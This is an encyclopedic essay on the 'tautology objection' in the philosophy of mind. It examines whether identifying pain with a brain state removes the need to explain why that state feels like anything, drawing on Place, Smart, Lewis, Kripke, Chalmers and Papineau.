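# The tautology objection and the question of why brain states feel like something

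## What the question asks and what the tautology objection says

The tautology objection is an argument in the philosophy of mind that the way an experience feels needs no explanation. It relies on the *identity theory*, the view that each kind of experience is a kind of brain state, not something the brain state causes. Many philosophers think that pain is a brain state in the same sense that water is H2O. According to the objection, if they are right, nobody has to explain why that brain state hurts, because the brain state and the pain are the same thing, and it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. Others reply that even if the two are identical, the hurting could be just as puzzling as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* traces the identity theory's modern form to papers that U. T. Place and Herbert Feigl published in the 1950s.

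A cook puts her hand on a hot pan, snatches it back, swears and holds it under the cold tap. We can explain how the burn caused all this by describing what happened in her nerves and muscles. In *Materialism and Qualia*, the philosopher Joseph Levine (1983) sketched such an explanation for a sharp piece of metal, which pierces the skin and excites nerve endings. These excite further fibres, which set off the body's means of avoidance. The explanation for a hot pan would differ only in its first steps. But we can also ask why the burn hurt. It felt a certain way to the cook, and nothing in the account of her nerves seems to explain why the state she was in should feel like that, or like anything.

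The *functional role* of a state is what typically causes it and what it typically causes. Injury typically causes pain, for example, and pain typically causes avoidance and complaint. A *mechanism* is the set of parts and activities that together perform a function, such as detecting injury or triggering withdrawal. The *phenomenal character* of an experience is what the experience is like for the one who has it, such as the way a burn hurts. Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) made the phrase "what it is like" standard. An organism has conscious states, he wrote, if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism. Presumably there is something it is like to be a bat finding its way by sonar, though we cannot imagine what. Nagel did not dispute that pain makes people pull their hands away, but he thought there was more to pain than this, since one could ascribe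 the same functional states to a robot that behaved like a person and experienced nothing.

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, David Chalmers (1995) argued that we explain how a system performs a function by specifying a mechanism that performs it. By "function" he means any causal role in producing behaviour. He called the problems that can be solved this way the "easy problems" of consciousness. They include how we focus attention and how we report on our own mental states, though he guessed that working out the details would take a century or two. The "hard problem" is why performing these functions is accompanied by experience.

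Chalmers's test is what a listener can sensibly ask once she knows the mechanism. If she learns how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, and then complains that no one has told her how DNA is a gene, she has misunderstood the word "gene", because a gene just is whatever does that job. Chalmers thinks she makes no such mistake if she hears a full account of how the cook's nervous system registers the burn and moves the arm, and then asks why it hurt. Some of his opponents dispute this last claim. In *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, a reply to his critics, Chalmers admits that his arguments start from a notion of experience that he has already distinguished from every functional notion.

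### The argument and its two versions

Applied to pain, with "C-fibre firing" as the name of the brain state, the objection runs:

1. Pain is C-fibre firing. There is one state, and "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are two expressions for it.
2. So to ask why C-fibre firing feels like pain is to ask why that state is the state it is.
3. Nobody can explain why a thing is itself, and nobody needs to.
4. So the question why C-fibre firing feels like pain needs no answer.

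"Tautology objection" is a convenient label for this argument, not an established name. The label is slightly loose, because a tautology in logic is true by its form alone, like "pain is pain", and "pain is C-fibre firing" does not have that form.

"C-fibre firing" is a placeholder. Real C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that run from the skin and other tissues towards the spinal cord, so they lie outside the brain, and no party to the debate thinks that neuroscientists have found pain in them. In *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?* (2010), David Papineau calls the example an "expository convenience". In a later handbook chapter, *The Problem of Consciousness*, he uses "prefrontal nociceptive-specific neurons" (brain cells that respond to injury) instead, and the argument is unchanged. The argument doesn't require pain to be the firing of a particular kind of nerve cell either. Octopuses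 may feel pain with quite different tissue from ours, and in that case pain might be something more abstract, such as having some inner state that injury causes and that in turn causes avoidance. Papineau says he is neutral about which it is.

For the tautology objection to work, its first premise has to identify the hurting itself, and not just the event that hurts, with something physical or functional. Some philosophers accept that the cook's pain is an event in her brain but hold that its painful feel is a separate property from its electrical and chemical ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, one person may be both professor of anatomy and dean of the medical school, yet being professor of anatomy is not the same property as being dean. If pain were like this, one could still ask why a brain event with those electrical properties should also have that feel, without asking why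 a thing is itself.

The objection has two versions because people have defended its premise in two different ways. In the first, the link between pain and the brain is true by definition. To be in pain just means to be in a state with pain's functional role, so whoever finds the brain state with that role has found pain, much as whoever finds the carrier of heredity has found the gene. In the second, the identity is a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O, and does not follow from the meanings of the words. But scientists would still have discovered only that a certain thing is itself. Chalmers draws nearly the same distinction in his reply to his critics. His "type-A" materialists deny that anything beyond the functions needs explaining, while his "type-B" materialists grant that experience and function are distinct concepts but connect them by an identity that has to be discovered.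 The two distinctions don't match exactly, because Chalmers describes type-B materialists as accepting that there is a distinct problem, and Papineau, who thinks the identities are discoveries, does not think they leave one.

Papineau also made his case for a general audience in a March 2020 essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, which Mind Matters' *Philosopher* (2020), a hostile article, quotes at length. He says the hard problem is supposed to be the problem of what our idea of consciousness refers to. He thinks the obvious answer is "brain processes that feel like something", and he asks what is so hard about that. An online commenter quoted in the same article replied that we knew this already, and that the real question is how those brain processes are "able to feel like something". The commenter has a point about the wording, since Papineau's answer takes for granted that the processes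 feel like something. But the retort may not damage his view, because if the feel is nothing over and above the process, there is no further ability to explain.

Brian McLaughlin, a philosopher at Rutgers University, stated the objection more carefully in a June 2026 interview with Tony Sobrado. People usually ask why a brain state gives rise to pain and not to some other experience, or to none. McLaughlin and Sobrado (2026) point out in *The Nature of Subjective Experience* that nothing gives rise to itself, so the question presupposes that the brain state and the pain are two different things. If the identity theory is true, the question is wrong-headed. McLaughlin adds that this claim is conditional and that the theory faces formidable challenges. He thinks it can meet them, and he also thinks the hard problem is a real problem.

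The charge of tautology can also be turned against the identity theorist. If "pain is C-fibre firing" means only that something is itself, a critic can say, then it explains nothing. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, report a similar complaint. They reject *physicalism*, the view that everything, including experience, is physical or fixed by the physical, and they describe critics who think the identity theorist has solved nothing and has merely made feeling and brain process one "by definition". That criticism is fair to the version of the theory that rests on a definition, but not to the version whose defenders claim to have evidence. The broader worry applies to both versions. Someone who thinks an identity is too trivial to need explaining has to say how it could be substantial enough to explain anything else.

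### Identity, correlation and cause

If neuroscientists found that people are in pain when, and only when, their C-fibres fire, they would have found a correlation, of which McLaughlin lists six rival accounts. The firing might cause the pain, constitute it, or realise it, which is roughly to fill the role that defines it. The pain might emerge from the firing under some basic law of nature. The firing might be a specific way of being in pain, as being scarlet is a specific way of being red. Or the firing might be the pain. No two of these accounts can both be right, and the correlation alone would not be enough to decide among them.

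Causation relates two separate events, such as a burn and the cook's shout, whereas identity involves only one thing. Identity also has no direction. If pain is C-fibre firing, then C-fibre firing is pain, and the identity doesn't make the brain side more real. *Quantum information theoretic approach to the hard problem of consciousness* (2025) starts from the mental side, claiming that the mind is what exists and that activity in certain neurons is what the pain "looks like to external observers". It reaches the familiar conclusion that a brain which is already sentient has no experience left to produce.

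To get from the correlation to the identity, McLaughlin suggests replacing the usual question with the question of why people are in pain when and only when their C-fibres fire. This question does not presuppose that the pain and the firing are two things, and he thinks it badly needs an answer. His answer is that the pain is the firing. He would justify the identity as the best explanation of the correlation, while allowing that the identity itself has no explanation. Colin McGinn, in *Against Identity Theories*, objects to how people describe this step. He writes that brain scientists have discovered a correlation, which philosophers then claim to be an identity, and that this is quite unlike tracking a planet across the sky and finding that it is also the one known by another name. He is right that the identity is a further claim. But chemists did not identify salt with sodium chloride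 by tracking it either. On Papineau's account, they noticed that the two were always found together, with some of the same causes and effects, and concluded that they were the same thing.

### How an identity can be news

McGinn's planet, Venus, is the standard example of an informative identity. Venus appears in the evening sky at some times of year and before sunrise at others, and people had names for the evening star and the morning star before they knew that these were one planet. "The evening star is the morning star" therefore states an astronomical discovery, while "the evening star is the evening star" is trivial. Yet both sentences are about the same planet being identical to itself. The first is informative because it picks out the planet in two ways, and a person can understand both without knowing that they pick out the same thing.

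Philosophers call a truth *a priori* if understanding the concepts is enough to know it, and *a posteriori* if knowing it also requires observation. It is a priori that triangles have three sides, but a posteriori that the evening star is the morning star. It is also a posteriori that lightning is an electric discharge, which is one of Place's comparisons for consciousness and the brain. We recognize lightning by looking, but we know from theory and experiment that it is a discharge. Similarly, the cook picks out her pain by how it feels, and a physiologist might pick out the same state with electrodes. They think of the state in different ways, but that does not show that they are thinking of two things.

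It does not show that they are thinking of one, either, and Nagel had a reservation about the comparison. When someone tells us that X is Y, we usually have some idea of how both terms could refer to the same thing. For Venus, a diagram of the orbits explains this. That understanding comes from a background theory, not from the word "is", and Nagel thought we had no such theory for pain and the brain. He concluded that we do not yet understand how physicalism could be true, not that it is false.

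### Why a true identity could not have been false

The early identity theorists called their thesis contingent, meaning that it is true but might not have been. They thought this because people had to discover it. Aristotle, for example, believed that the brain was for cooling the blood. In the early 1970s Saul Kripke distinguished being contingent from having to be discovered, and most later writers on both sides have followed him.

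His argument, as McLaughlin sets it out, has two premises. Everything is necessarily identical with itself. And if A is B, then whatever is true of A is true of B. Now suppose that A is B. It is true of B that it is necessarily identical with B. So the same is true of A, and A is necessarily identical with B. In symbols, with □ for "necessarily":

A = B, □(B = B), therefore □(A = B).

A true identity statement is necessary if both sides are *rigid designators*, Kripke's term for expressions that pick out the same thing in every possible situation in which they pick out anything. "Benjamin Franklin" is rigid, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because it would have picked out Newton if Newton had invented them first. "Benjamin Franklin is the inventor of bifocals" is therefore true but not necessary. Kripke counted proper names as rigid, along with words for kinds such as "water", "heat"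 and "pain". "Water is H2O" is therefore necessary, even though it is also a posteriori and took centuries of chemistry to establish.

Papineau supports the third premise of the objection by arguing that we need to explain only what might have been different, and that no identity might have been different. One can ask why Samuel Clemens had a second name, Mark Twain, or why nobody mentioned it earlier, but it makes no sense to ask why Twain was Clemens. The example is persuasive, but the principle needs more defence than he gives it there, since theorems of arithmetic could not have been otherwise either, and people reasonably ask why they hold.

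Kripke himself used necessity against the identity theory. As Levine reports the argument, it seems possible that there could be heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibre firing. If the identities are true, neither is possible, so anyone who accepts them has to explain why they seem possible. This is easy for heat, because we are really imagining something else that feels warm to us but is not the motion of molecules. The same explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that the pain identity is false. Levine thought this went too far, and took the persistent appearance of possibility as evidence about our powers of explanation, not about what pain is.

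### Four positions

David Lewis held that experiences are defined by their causal roles, so a brain state that plays the role of pain is pain, and there is nothing further to ask. Papineau holds that the identity between pain and a brain state is a discovery, but agrees that nothing is left to explain once we really accept it. Levine holds that the identity may be true and still leave the way pain feels unexplained, which he named the "explanatory gap". Chalmers and Frank Jackson have argued that if physicalism were true, the facts about pain would have to follow by reasoning alone from a complete physical description of the world, as they think the facts about water do, but that the facts about pain do not follow.

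## The view that the link between pain and the brain is true by definition

The first modern identity theorists did not think that the meaning of the word "pain" involved the brain. Place (1956) gave three reasons in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?*. People can describe their pains without knowing that they have brains. A person finds out whether she is in pain in a completely different way from how a physiologist finds out what her nerves are doing. And it is not a contradiction to say that someone has a pain while nothing is going on in his brain.

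Place still believed that consciousness was a brain process, and he explained how it could be by distinguishing two uses of the word "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" uses the "is" of definition, so anyone who understands both expressions can see that it must be true. "His table is an old packing case" uses the "is" of composition. The meanings of "table" and "packing case" are unrelated, so someone has to look to find out whether the statement is true, but the table and the packing case are still one object. Place thought that "consciousness is a process in the brain" also used the "is" of composition. He suspected that philosophers who ruled it out on logical grounds had looked for a connection in meaning, failed to find one, and concluded that there must be two things, although the same reasoning would imply that no table could be a packing case.

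The table is an easy example because it involves only one table, while the claim about consciousness covers every conscious state. Place thought that if all tables were packing cases, we would come to treat being a packing case as part of what "table" means. If every pain is a brain process, we might therefore expect the word "pain" to imply a brain process. He argued that it doesn't because we can hardly ever observe both at the same time. Similarly, a cloud looks like a fleecy mass from a distance, but when we are inside it we see droplets and call it fog. The word "cloud" therefore doesn't imply droplets, and a fairy tale could describe a cloud of solid fibrous tissue without contradiction, even though real clouds consist only of droplets or other particles.

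An observer can walk into a cloud and watch one view turn into the other, but the cook can't observe her own nerve impulses however closely she attends to her burn. Place therefore preferred his comparison with lightning, where looking doesn't reveal the electric charges either. Flashes and discharges always occurring together isn't enough to show that they are the same thing, because the tides follow the moon and nobody takes a record of tide levels to be a record of the moon. Place's test was whether the scientific observations, together with the relevant theory, directly explain the everyday ones. Lightning meets this test because a discharge through the air produces just the kind of stimulation that makes people report a flash, whereas the moon acts on the sea and not on the man measuring it.

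By this test, pain is a brain process if events in the cook's brain can explain what she reports about her burn. Place thought such an explanation would be easier to give than it looks. People suppose that someone who describes an experience is reading off the properties of an object on a kind of inner screen, a mistake he called the "phenomenological fallacy". If a man reports a green after-image (the patch that lingers after a bright light), they look for something green in him and find nothing. According to Place, the man means only that he is having the sort of experience he normally has when he looks at a green patch of light. This account needs no green object, but it still refers to an experience, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Chalmers later objected that Place had left the word "experience" unanalysed.

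Another problem is that Place's test does not rule out *epiphenomenalism*, the view that brain states cause non-physical experiences, which themselves cause nothing. On this view, the cook's brain state causes her to say "it hurts" and also causes a separate pain. An epiphenomenalist can accept everything the physiologist says about the cook's reports, so the cook's pain would pass the test even if it were not a brain process.

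### Smart and Max Black's objection

J. J. C. Smart, whom Place had converted to the identity theory, saw this difficulty. In *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), he agreed with Place that the identity was not a matter of meaning. He thought that observation could show that sensations are processes in the brain rather than in the heart or the liver, but that no experiment could decide between the identity theory and epiphenomenalism. He chose the identity theory because it is simpler. Epiphenomenalism reminded him of the theory of Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God had made the earth about 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse's theory, but it contained far too many *brute facts*, facts with no further explanation. Smart thought that laws linking billions of neurons to a simple sensation would be equally odd brute facts.

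He then considered eight objections. He was least confident of his answer to the third, which he thought Max Black had first put to him. If "pain is C-fibre firing" is a discovery like the one about Venus, the cook and the physiologist must be identifying one state by two different properties. The physiologist uses a physical property, but the cook seems to use the way the state hurts. So even if the pain is a brain state, that state has a further property missing from the physiologist's account, and we can ask why the state has that property.

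Smart answered that the cook does not pick out her state by any special mental property. On his account, a man who says he has an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on in him like what goes on when he is awake with his eyes open and an orange is in front of him in good light. Smart called such language *topic-neutral* because it leaves open whether what is going on is physical. Someone who hears a noise next door can truly say that somebody is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor, even though the doctor is the only person there. Similarly, the cook can report that something is going on in her like what goes on when a pan burns her, and what is going on can turn out to be C-fibre firing.

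This works only if people can notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart admitted that he was not sure they could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chalmers also objected that if "something is going on" covers everything in the man's body, it includes his heartbeat and does not single out the after-image. But if it covers only experiences, Smart has brought back the notion he was trying to do without. Smart replied that his formula picks out what *typically* goes on in such circumstances, and the heart beats at other times too. Smart (2006) still called the idea "absolutely vital", since without it the identity theorist would have to accept non-physical properties.

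The answer to Black has a drawback, which Ned Block explains in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*. The property by which the cook picks out her pain could be mental, physical, non-physical or topic-neutral, or she might pick out the pain directly, without using any such property. If the property is mental or physical, Black's question seems to arise again about that property, and if it is non-physical, physicalism is false. This pushes the physicalist towards the topic-neutral option. But topic-neutral properties are functional ones, and Stephen White argued that the cook could be using a functional property only if her concept of pain had a functional definition. Block rejects such definitions and thinks a physicalist can answer Black without them. Smart had begun by denying that the identity was a matter of meaning, but his defence of it brought him close to defining the words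 for experiences.

### The argument of Lewis and Armstrong

David Lewis took this view further in *An Argument for the Identity Theory* (1966), using the example of a combination lock for a bicycle chain. Being unlocked means being in the state that setting the right combination typically causes, and that typically causes the lock to open at a gentle pull. We can know this without knowing what is inside the lock. If we take it apart, we find a row of slotted discs. Setting the right combination lines up the slots, which allows the lock to open. So for this lock, being unlocked is having the slots lined up.

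Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, set out the same argument for mental states in three lines. For pain it runs:

1. Pain is the state that occupies a certain functional role: injury typically causes it, and it typically causes avoidance and complaint. (This is what "pain" means.)
2. C-fibre firing is the state that occupies that role. (This is what physiologists find.)
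3. So pain is C-fibre firing.

D. M. Armstrong independently reached the same view in a 1968 book. He defined a mental state as a state "apt for bringing about a certain sort of behaviour" and, in some cases, also apt to result from a certain sort of stimulus.

Lewis had to explain how a word that people learn as children could have such a definition. He imagines a detective in a drawing room who reconstructs a murder. In the detective's story, X, Y and Z conspired, Y set a bomb in the attic, and X fired through the French windows. The audience has never heard these names and learns what they mean from the story alone. If the story turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and of nobody else, it follows that X, Y and Z are Plum, Peacock and Mustard, and nobody has to propose this as a further hypothesis.

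Our everyday commonplaces about the mind are the detective's story. We all know that injuries hurt, that people try to get away from what hurts them, that toothache is a kind of pain, and so on. Lewis joins these commonplaces into one long sentence, T[t], in which t stands for the list of all our words for mental states. Replacing those words with variables leaves T[x], which mentions only stimuli, behaviour, and what causes what. The definition is then

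t = the x such that T[x].

Lewis defines mental states as whichever states together fit the commonplaces. Pain's effects include other mental states, such as the wish that it would stop, so defining "pain" on its own would be circular. Lewis avoids this by defining all the mental-state words at once. He also allows a few of the commonplaces to be wrong.

Smart appealed to simplicity to get from the correlation to the identity, but Lewis deduces the identity from the meaning of "pain" and a finding in physiology. We don't yet have the finding, but he had a general reason to expect it. Avoidance and complaint are physical events, and he thought physical events never need a non-physical explanation, so whatever typically causes them must be physical. The epiphenomenalist's extra pain would be like a motor's "power on" light, which is lit whenever the motor runs but doesn't make it run. Because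 this extra pain would cause nothing, it could not be pain by Lewis's definition.

### Why this brain state is pain

Only the first line of the argument is true by definition. The conclusion also depends on what physiologists find. Someone who asks why a lock is unlocked when its slots line up is not asking why a thing is itself. A locksmith can explain that the lock then opens at a gentle pull, which is all we mean by "unlocked". In the same way, if someone asks why C-fibre firing is pain, Lewis can reply that injury causes it, that it makes people pull away and complain, and that "pain" is our word for the state that does this. The first two claims come from physiology and the third from the definition. The literal version of the tautology objection therefore gets its conclusion slightly wrong, because the question does need an answer, and it has an easy one if Lewis is right about the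 meaning of "pain".

Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, explains how this fits with the fact that everything is necessarily itself. Some other state could have occupied the role, and then "pain" would have picked out that state. So "pain" is not rigid, but works like "the inventor of bifocals", whereas Kripke thought it was rigid. Lewis asks us to remember a severe pain, and then to imagine a situation as similar as possible in which a different state played the same role. He thinks we could not tell the two situations apart. But if "pain" were rigid, there would be no pain in the second situation, and we could easily tell them apart.

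Kripke's supporters can agree that the second situation would hurt, and say that this is because pain is a feeling and not whatever state plays the role. Pelman, in *Metaphysics of Pain; Semantics of 'Pain'*, treats the dispute as being about which account better fits our strong intuition that whatever feels like pain is pain, and whatever is pain feels like pain. Lewis shares this intuition and thinks that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing, so a theory of which states are pain is already a theory of how they feel. If he is right, the question about phenomenal character has the same easy answer as the question about the word.

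### Mad pain and Martian pain

Lewis defined pain by its typical causes and effects, and he invented two characters to test the definition. A madman feels pain when he exercises moderately on an empty stomach. The pain turns his mind to mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he has no wish to be rid of it. A Martian reacts to injury just as we do but has a hydraulic mind with no neurons. When someone pinches him, small cavities in his feet fill with fluid. Lewis thought both characters were possible and would be in pain. The Martian could not be in pain if pain were simply a certain kind of nerve firing, and the madman could not be if pain were simply whatever plays that causal role in the individual.

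Lewis's solution is that a creature is in pain if it is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. He gives four considerations for choosing the population. It might be us, since "pain" is our word; the creature should belong to it; the creature should preferably not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays the role in human beings generally, and the Martian because he is in the state that plays it in Martians. The identity is therefore local, like the one for the lock. Human pain might be C-fibre firing and Martian pain the filling of cavities.

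This gives the right verdict on both characters, but it makes the madman's pain depend on other people. Suppose everyone else died, and his descendants, with brains like his, became the normal human beings. A different state would then play the role of pain in the species. Depending on how we weigh the four considerations, the state he gets into after exercise might no longer count as pain, although nothing in his head had changed. If so, it would also have stopped hurting, since Lewis holds that being pain and feeling painful are the same. It is hard to believe that how a man feels could depend on how many others are built like him. Most people who accept that the madman is in pain probably do so because they imagine his state feeling to him as theirs feels to them, not because they have considered its role in the rest of the species. If that is right, the example suggests that we have a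 way of thinking about pain that does not depend on its role.

### Is there more to the concept than the role?

In *A Defense of Dualism*, John Foster asks whether a person blind from birth could work out the full character of visual experience from the physiology and functional organisation of sighted people. If our concepts of experiences were only concepts of roles, such a person should be able to. Foster thinks he clearly could not. Similarly, a person who had never felt pain might learn everything about what causes it and what it causes, and still not know what a burn feels like.

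Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, answers a version of this objection that uses Vegemite, a yeast spread, as its example. Nobody can learn from lessons what it is like to taste Vegemite, but Lewis thinks that people who taste it gain abilities and not information. They can now recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compares them to a machine that stores facts and also makes templates of the patterns it encounters. If the machine had a full description of a pattern it had never encountered, it would have all the information about that pattern but no template of it. Lewis admits that it would be a "defeat" for his view if there were information about experience that no account of physical facts and functional roles could contain.

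The reply may well be right about what the taster gains. But people also use their ability to recognise pain when they apply the word "pain". The cook can tell that she is in pain from how it feels, without inferring it from the pan and her own swearing. Lewis would say that this recognition is one of pain's typical effects and so belongs to its role. His critics would say that it is an effect of the feeling, which the definition still does not mention. Neither side can settle this by describing the role more fully.

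Lewis called the definition a working hypothesis, testable like any other hypothesis about what words mean, and said that he had not tested it. His one piece of evidence was that many philosophers had found it at least plausible that statements about the mind are really statements about behaviour. He thought this was because our commonplaces about the mind seem true by virtue of meaning. That is some reason to think that the role is part of what "pain" means, but not much reason to think that it is the whole meaning. By Lewis's own account, the definition makes epiphenomenalism contradictory. Epiphenomenalists may be wrong, but they do not seem to have misunderstood the word "pain". Lewis also thought it uncontroversial that pain is a feeling, yet English speakers in surveys generally allow that there can be pains which nobody feels. If ordinary usage does allow this, explaining why a state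 counts as pain would not by itself explain why it feels like anything.

### Life, light and heat

Other philosophers have defended a similar conclusion by comparing consciousness with things scientists have already explained. In the exchange that followed Chalmers's paper on the hard problem, Daniel Dennett imagined a vitalist, who believes that living things need more than physical processes, insisting on a "hard problem" of life. Paul Churchland imagined a nineteenth-century philosopher with the same worry about light, and Patricia Churchland drew a comparison with heat. In each case, someone might have wrongly thought that explaining the functions would leave something out, and people who think this about pain may be making the same mistake.

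Chalmers replied that in these cases only structure and function had ever needed explaining. Vitalists wanted to know how a merely physical system could reproduce, adapt and organise itself. They did not grant that it could do all this and then ask why it was also alive, and Chalmers pointed out that Dennett had to imagine a vitalist who did. A theory of heat has to explain why metals expand, how fires start, how heat passes from one thing to another, and why hot things feel hot. All but the last are functions, and physicists could reasonably leave the last to a theory of consciousness. Levine had already drawn much the same contrast between heat and pain. The case of light is similar. Churchland's philosopher appeals to the visibility of light, to a blind woman who has never seen it, and to a universe physically like ours in which everything is dark. Chalmers argued that all three appeals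 depend on the experience of seeing.

His historical claim may be too sweeping, since even one vitalist who thought of life as something over and above its functions would be an exception. But he has a second argument that does not depend on history. We observe clouds, flames and animals only from outside, through their structure and what they do, so we would have no reason to believe they have any further property. He thinks experience is different because we have it ourselves.

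Dennett denies that we find anything more in this case either. He says that when he examines his own experience, he finds only reactions and abilities, such as his ability to be moved to tears, and that nothing is left if we subtract the functions. Chalmers answers that several items on Dennett's list, such as feelings of foreboding, are not obviously just functions, and that the list omits the most obvious thing, the visual field in front of him. He also borrows an analogy from Gregg Rosenberg. A colour has hue, saturation and brightness. Without the hue, perhaps nothing worth calling a colour would remain, but a colour is not just its hue. Similarly, pain might be impossible without its functions and still be more than those functions.

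Chalmers adds that in his informal surveys a large majority of people, even at Dennett's own university, thought that something more than the functions needed explaining. Dennett accepts that his position is counterintuitive, and illusionists, who think that this something more only seems to exist, would expect this result. Popular opinion is weak evidence about what pain is, but the definitional version of the tautology objection depends on a claim about what people mean by "pain", and popular opinion is better evidence about that.

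## The view that a discovered identity needs no explanation

An identity theorist doesn't have to claim anything about what people mean by "pain". She can grant that the word has no functional definition, that people recognise their pain by how it feels, and that nobody could work out from the concepts alone that pain is C-fibre firing. Scientists would have to discover that, as they discovered that water is H2O. She can still make the tautology objection, provided that discovered identities, like those true by definition, need no explanation.

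Jaegwon Kim defended this claim in *On the Psycho-Physical Identity Theory* (1966). A correlation, he wrote, "cries out for an explanation". If H2O is present wherever water is, or if people are in pain when and only when they are in a certain brain state, we want to know why. We can answer that water is H2O, and that pain is that brain state. But Kim thought it was nonsense to then ask why water is H2O, just as it would be to ask why Cicero is Tully, since both names refer to the same Roman orator. According to *Theoretical Identities as Explanantia and Explananda* (Morris 2011), most philosophers have agreed with him on this, although Kim himself later denied that identities explain correlations.

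Morris reports that Robert Causey distinguished laws from identities by whether it makes sense to ask why two things always go together. If it does, a law links them; otherwise they are identical. This test is awkward for identity theorists, because it seems to most people to make sense to ask why C-fibre firing should be pain. Identity theorists therefore need an argument that the question makes no sense, despite how it seems.

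### Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens

The stock example is the writer Samuel Clemens, who published as Mark Twain. *Tagging the World* (Fazekas 2012) quotes a story about him by Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker. In the distant future, one group of historians studies Twain and another studies Clemens. At a conference, a Clemens scholar finds a list of the events in Twain's life, sees that they exactly match the events in Clemens's life, and asks what could explain the coincidence. Someone tells him that Twain was Clemens, which answers his question, and he has no further question about why Twain was Clemens.

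The argument from self-identity, which is the core of the tautology objection, applies the lesson to pain. If pain is C-fibre firing, this fact is just the fact that a certain state is itself, and nothing explains that. Papineau and Michael Tye have argued along these lines. Levine believes in the explanatory gap, but he agrees, in a passage that Morris quotes, that things are what they are and there is no sense in explaining why.

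In a 2002 book that Fazekas also quotes, Papineau argued that a chemist who claims to explain why a certain liquid is water is really explaining why H2O has no colour, smell or taste, and therefore why it fits the description by which people recognised water before chemistry. A physicist can similarly explain why a certain electric discharge lights up the sky. Both explain why a thing has some further feature, not why it is itself. Papineau thinks the cook's concept of pain contains no such description. She thinks of her pain directly, by what it is like, much as a name picks out a person without describing him. So there is no description for C-fibre firing to fit, and nothing of this kind to explain.

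A critic can draw the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. The chemical account of water satisfies us because it explains the features by which we know water. The cook knows her pain by how it feels, and she wanted that feeling explained.

A discovered identity also seems to be more than the fact that a thing is itself. The Clemens scholar always knew that Clemens was Clemens, but knowing this did not help him explain the coincidence. Morris bases a dilemma on this point: an identity informative enough to explain something may also be informative enough to have an explanation of its own.

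### Explaining what could not have been otherwise

Kim's passage relies on how odd the question sounds. Once Kripke had persuaded philosophers that true identities are necessary, identity theorists could offer another reason:

1. If pain is C-fibre firing, it could not have failed to be C-fibre firing.
2. It makes sense to explain why something is so only if it might not have been so.
3. So it makes no sense to explain why pain is C-fibre firing.

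Morris finds the second premise almost word for word in Andrew Melnyk's work, and Papineau relies on it too. The premise fits many everyday explanations. For example, a cook burned her hand because the pan was hot, and she would not have burned it if the pan had been cold.

It doesn't fit mathematics. If we add up the odd numbers from 1, we always get a square number: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. This could not have been otherwise, but a pupil who notices it can sensibly ask why, and her teacher can tell her. Lay out n rows of n counters. To get the next larger square, we add one counter to the end of each row, one to the end of each column, and one in the corner. That makes 2n + 1 counters, which is always the next odd number:

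n² + (2n + 1) = (n + 1)².

Identity theorists themselves explain necessary truths. They use the identity of pain with C-fibre firing to explain why people are in pain when and only when their C-fibres fire. Morris points out that if the identity could not have been false, neither could this correlation. By Melnyk's premise, it would then make no sense to explain the correlation either, yet explaining it was supposedly a main reason to believe the identity.

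Causey made a weaker claim, that identities have no causal or mechanistic explanation. That seems right, since nothing happened to make Twain Clemens. But nothing happened to make the odd numbers add up to squares either, and the pupil still got an explanation of that. An identity theorist might reply that truths about sums depend on simpler truths, whereas nothing is simpler than a thing's being itself. A thing's being itself may even have an explanation that appeals to nothing further. *Empty-Base Explanation* investigates this idea. Dough rises because it contains yeast and because a certain mechanism makes it rise. An empty-base explanation would have a counterpart to the mechanism but none to the yeast. Some metaphysicians think that facts of identity might hold in this way. If so, no explanation is missing, but that is because identities are so simple and has nothing to do with their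 necessity.

The identity theorist could also make the weaker claim that explanation has to stop somewhere. Closer to Truth's *The Bat and the Ghost* makes this case, pointing out that many dualists accept brute laws connecting brain states with experiences, yet reject brute necessary connections between them. That is a fair challenge to a dualist. But an identity theorist who relies on it gives up the tautology objection that there is no question to answer, and concedes that there is a question with a disappointing answer.

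### Papineau's challenge

Many philosophers agree with Chalmers and Jackson that we can derive the facts about water, but not the facts about pain, from the physical facts by reasoning alone. They think this is why only pain seems mysterious. Papineau doubts that we can derive even the facts about water this way, but his main argument does not depend on that doubt. He asks what such a derivation would explain that a discovered identity leaves unexplained, and considers four candidates.

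The obvious thing to explain is the identity between brain states and feelings. Papineau argues in a few lines that it needs no explanation because it is necessary. But mathematical truths are also necessary, and many of them can be explained. He would do better to argue that if a brain state and a feeling are the same thing, there is no need to explain why that thing is identical to itself.

Papineau then turns to what justifies our belief in the identity. Frank Jackson has maintained that without a derivation, materialists would have no basis for believing it. Papineau replies that ordinary evidence is enough, as it was for salt. Water and H2O both expand when they freeze, which is good evidence that they are one substance, and the evidence would be no better if expanding were part of the concept of water. The same goes for any causes and effects that pain shares with C-fibre firing. This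 seems right, and it puts Papineau close to Lewis. Both use pain's functional role to identify pain with a brain state, but Lewis takes the role to be the meaning of "pain", while Papineau treats it only as evidence of what pain is.

A third candidate is *realization*. If octopuses feel pain with different tissue from ours, C-fibre firing realizes pain in human beings without being identical to it, and Papineau agrees that we would want to know why it does. To explain this, we could find out what pain in general is, perhaps having some inner state with pain's functional role, and then show that C-fibre firing plays that role in us. Papineau holds that this explanation works just as well if we learn what pain in general is by discovery rather than from our concept of pain. He therefore allows, and answers, a "why" question very like the one the objection rules out. He would not allow the question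 of why having an inner state with that role should hurt, since on this account hurting is the same thing as having such a state.

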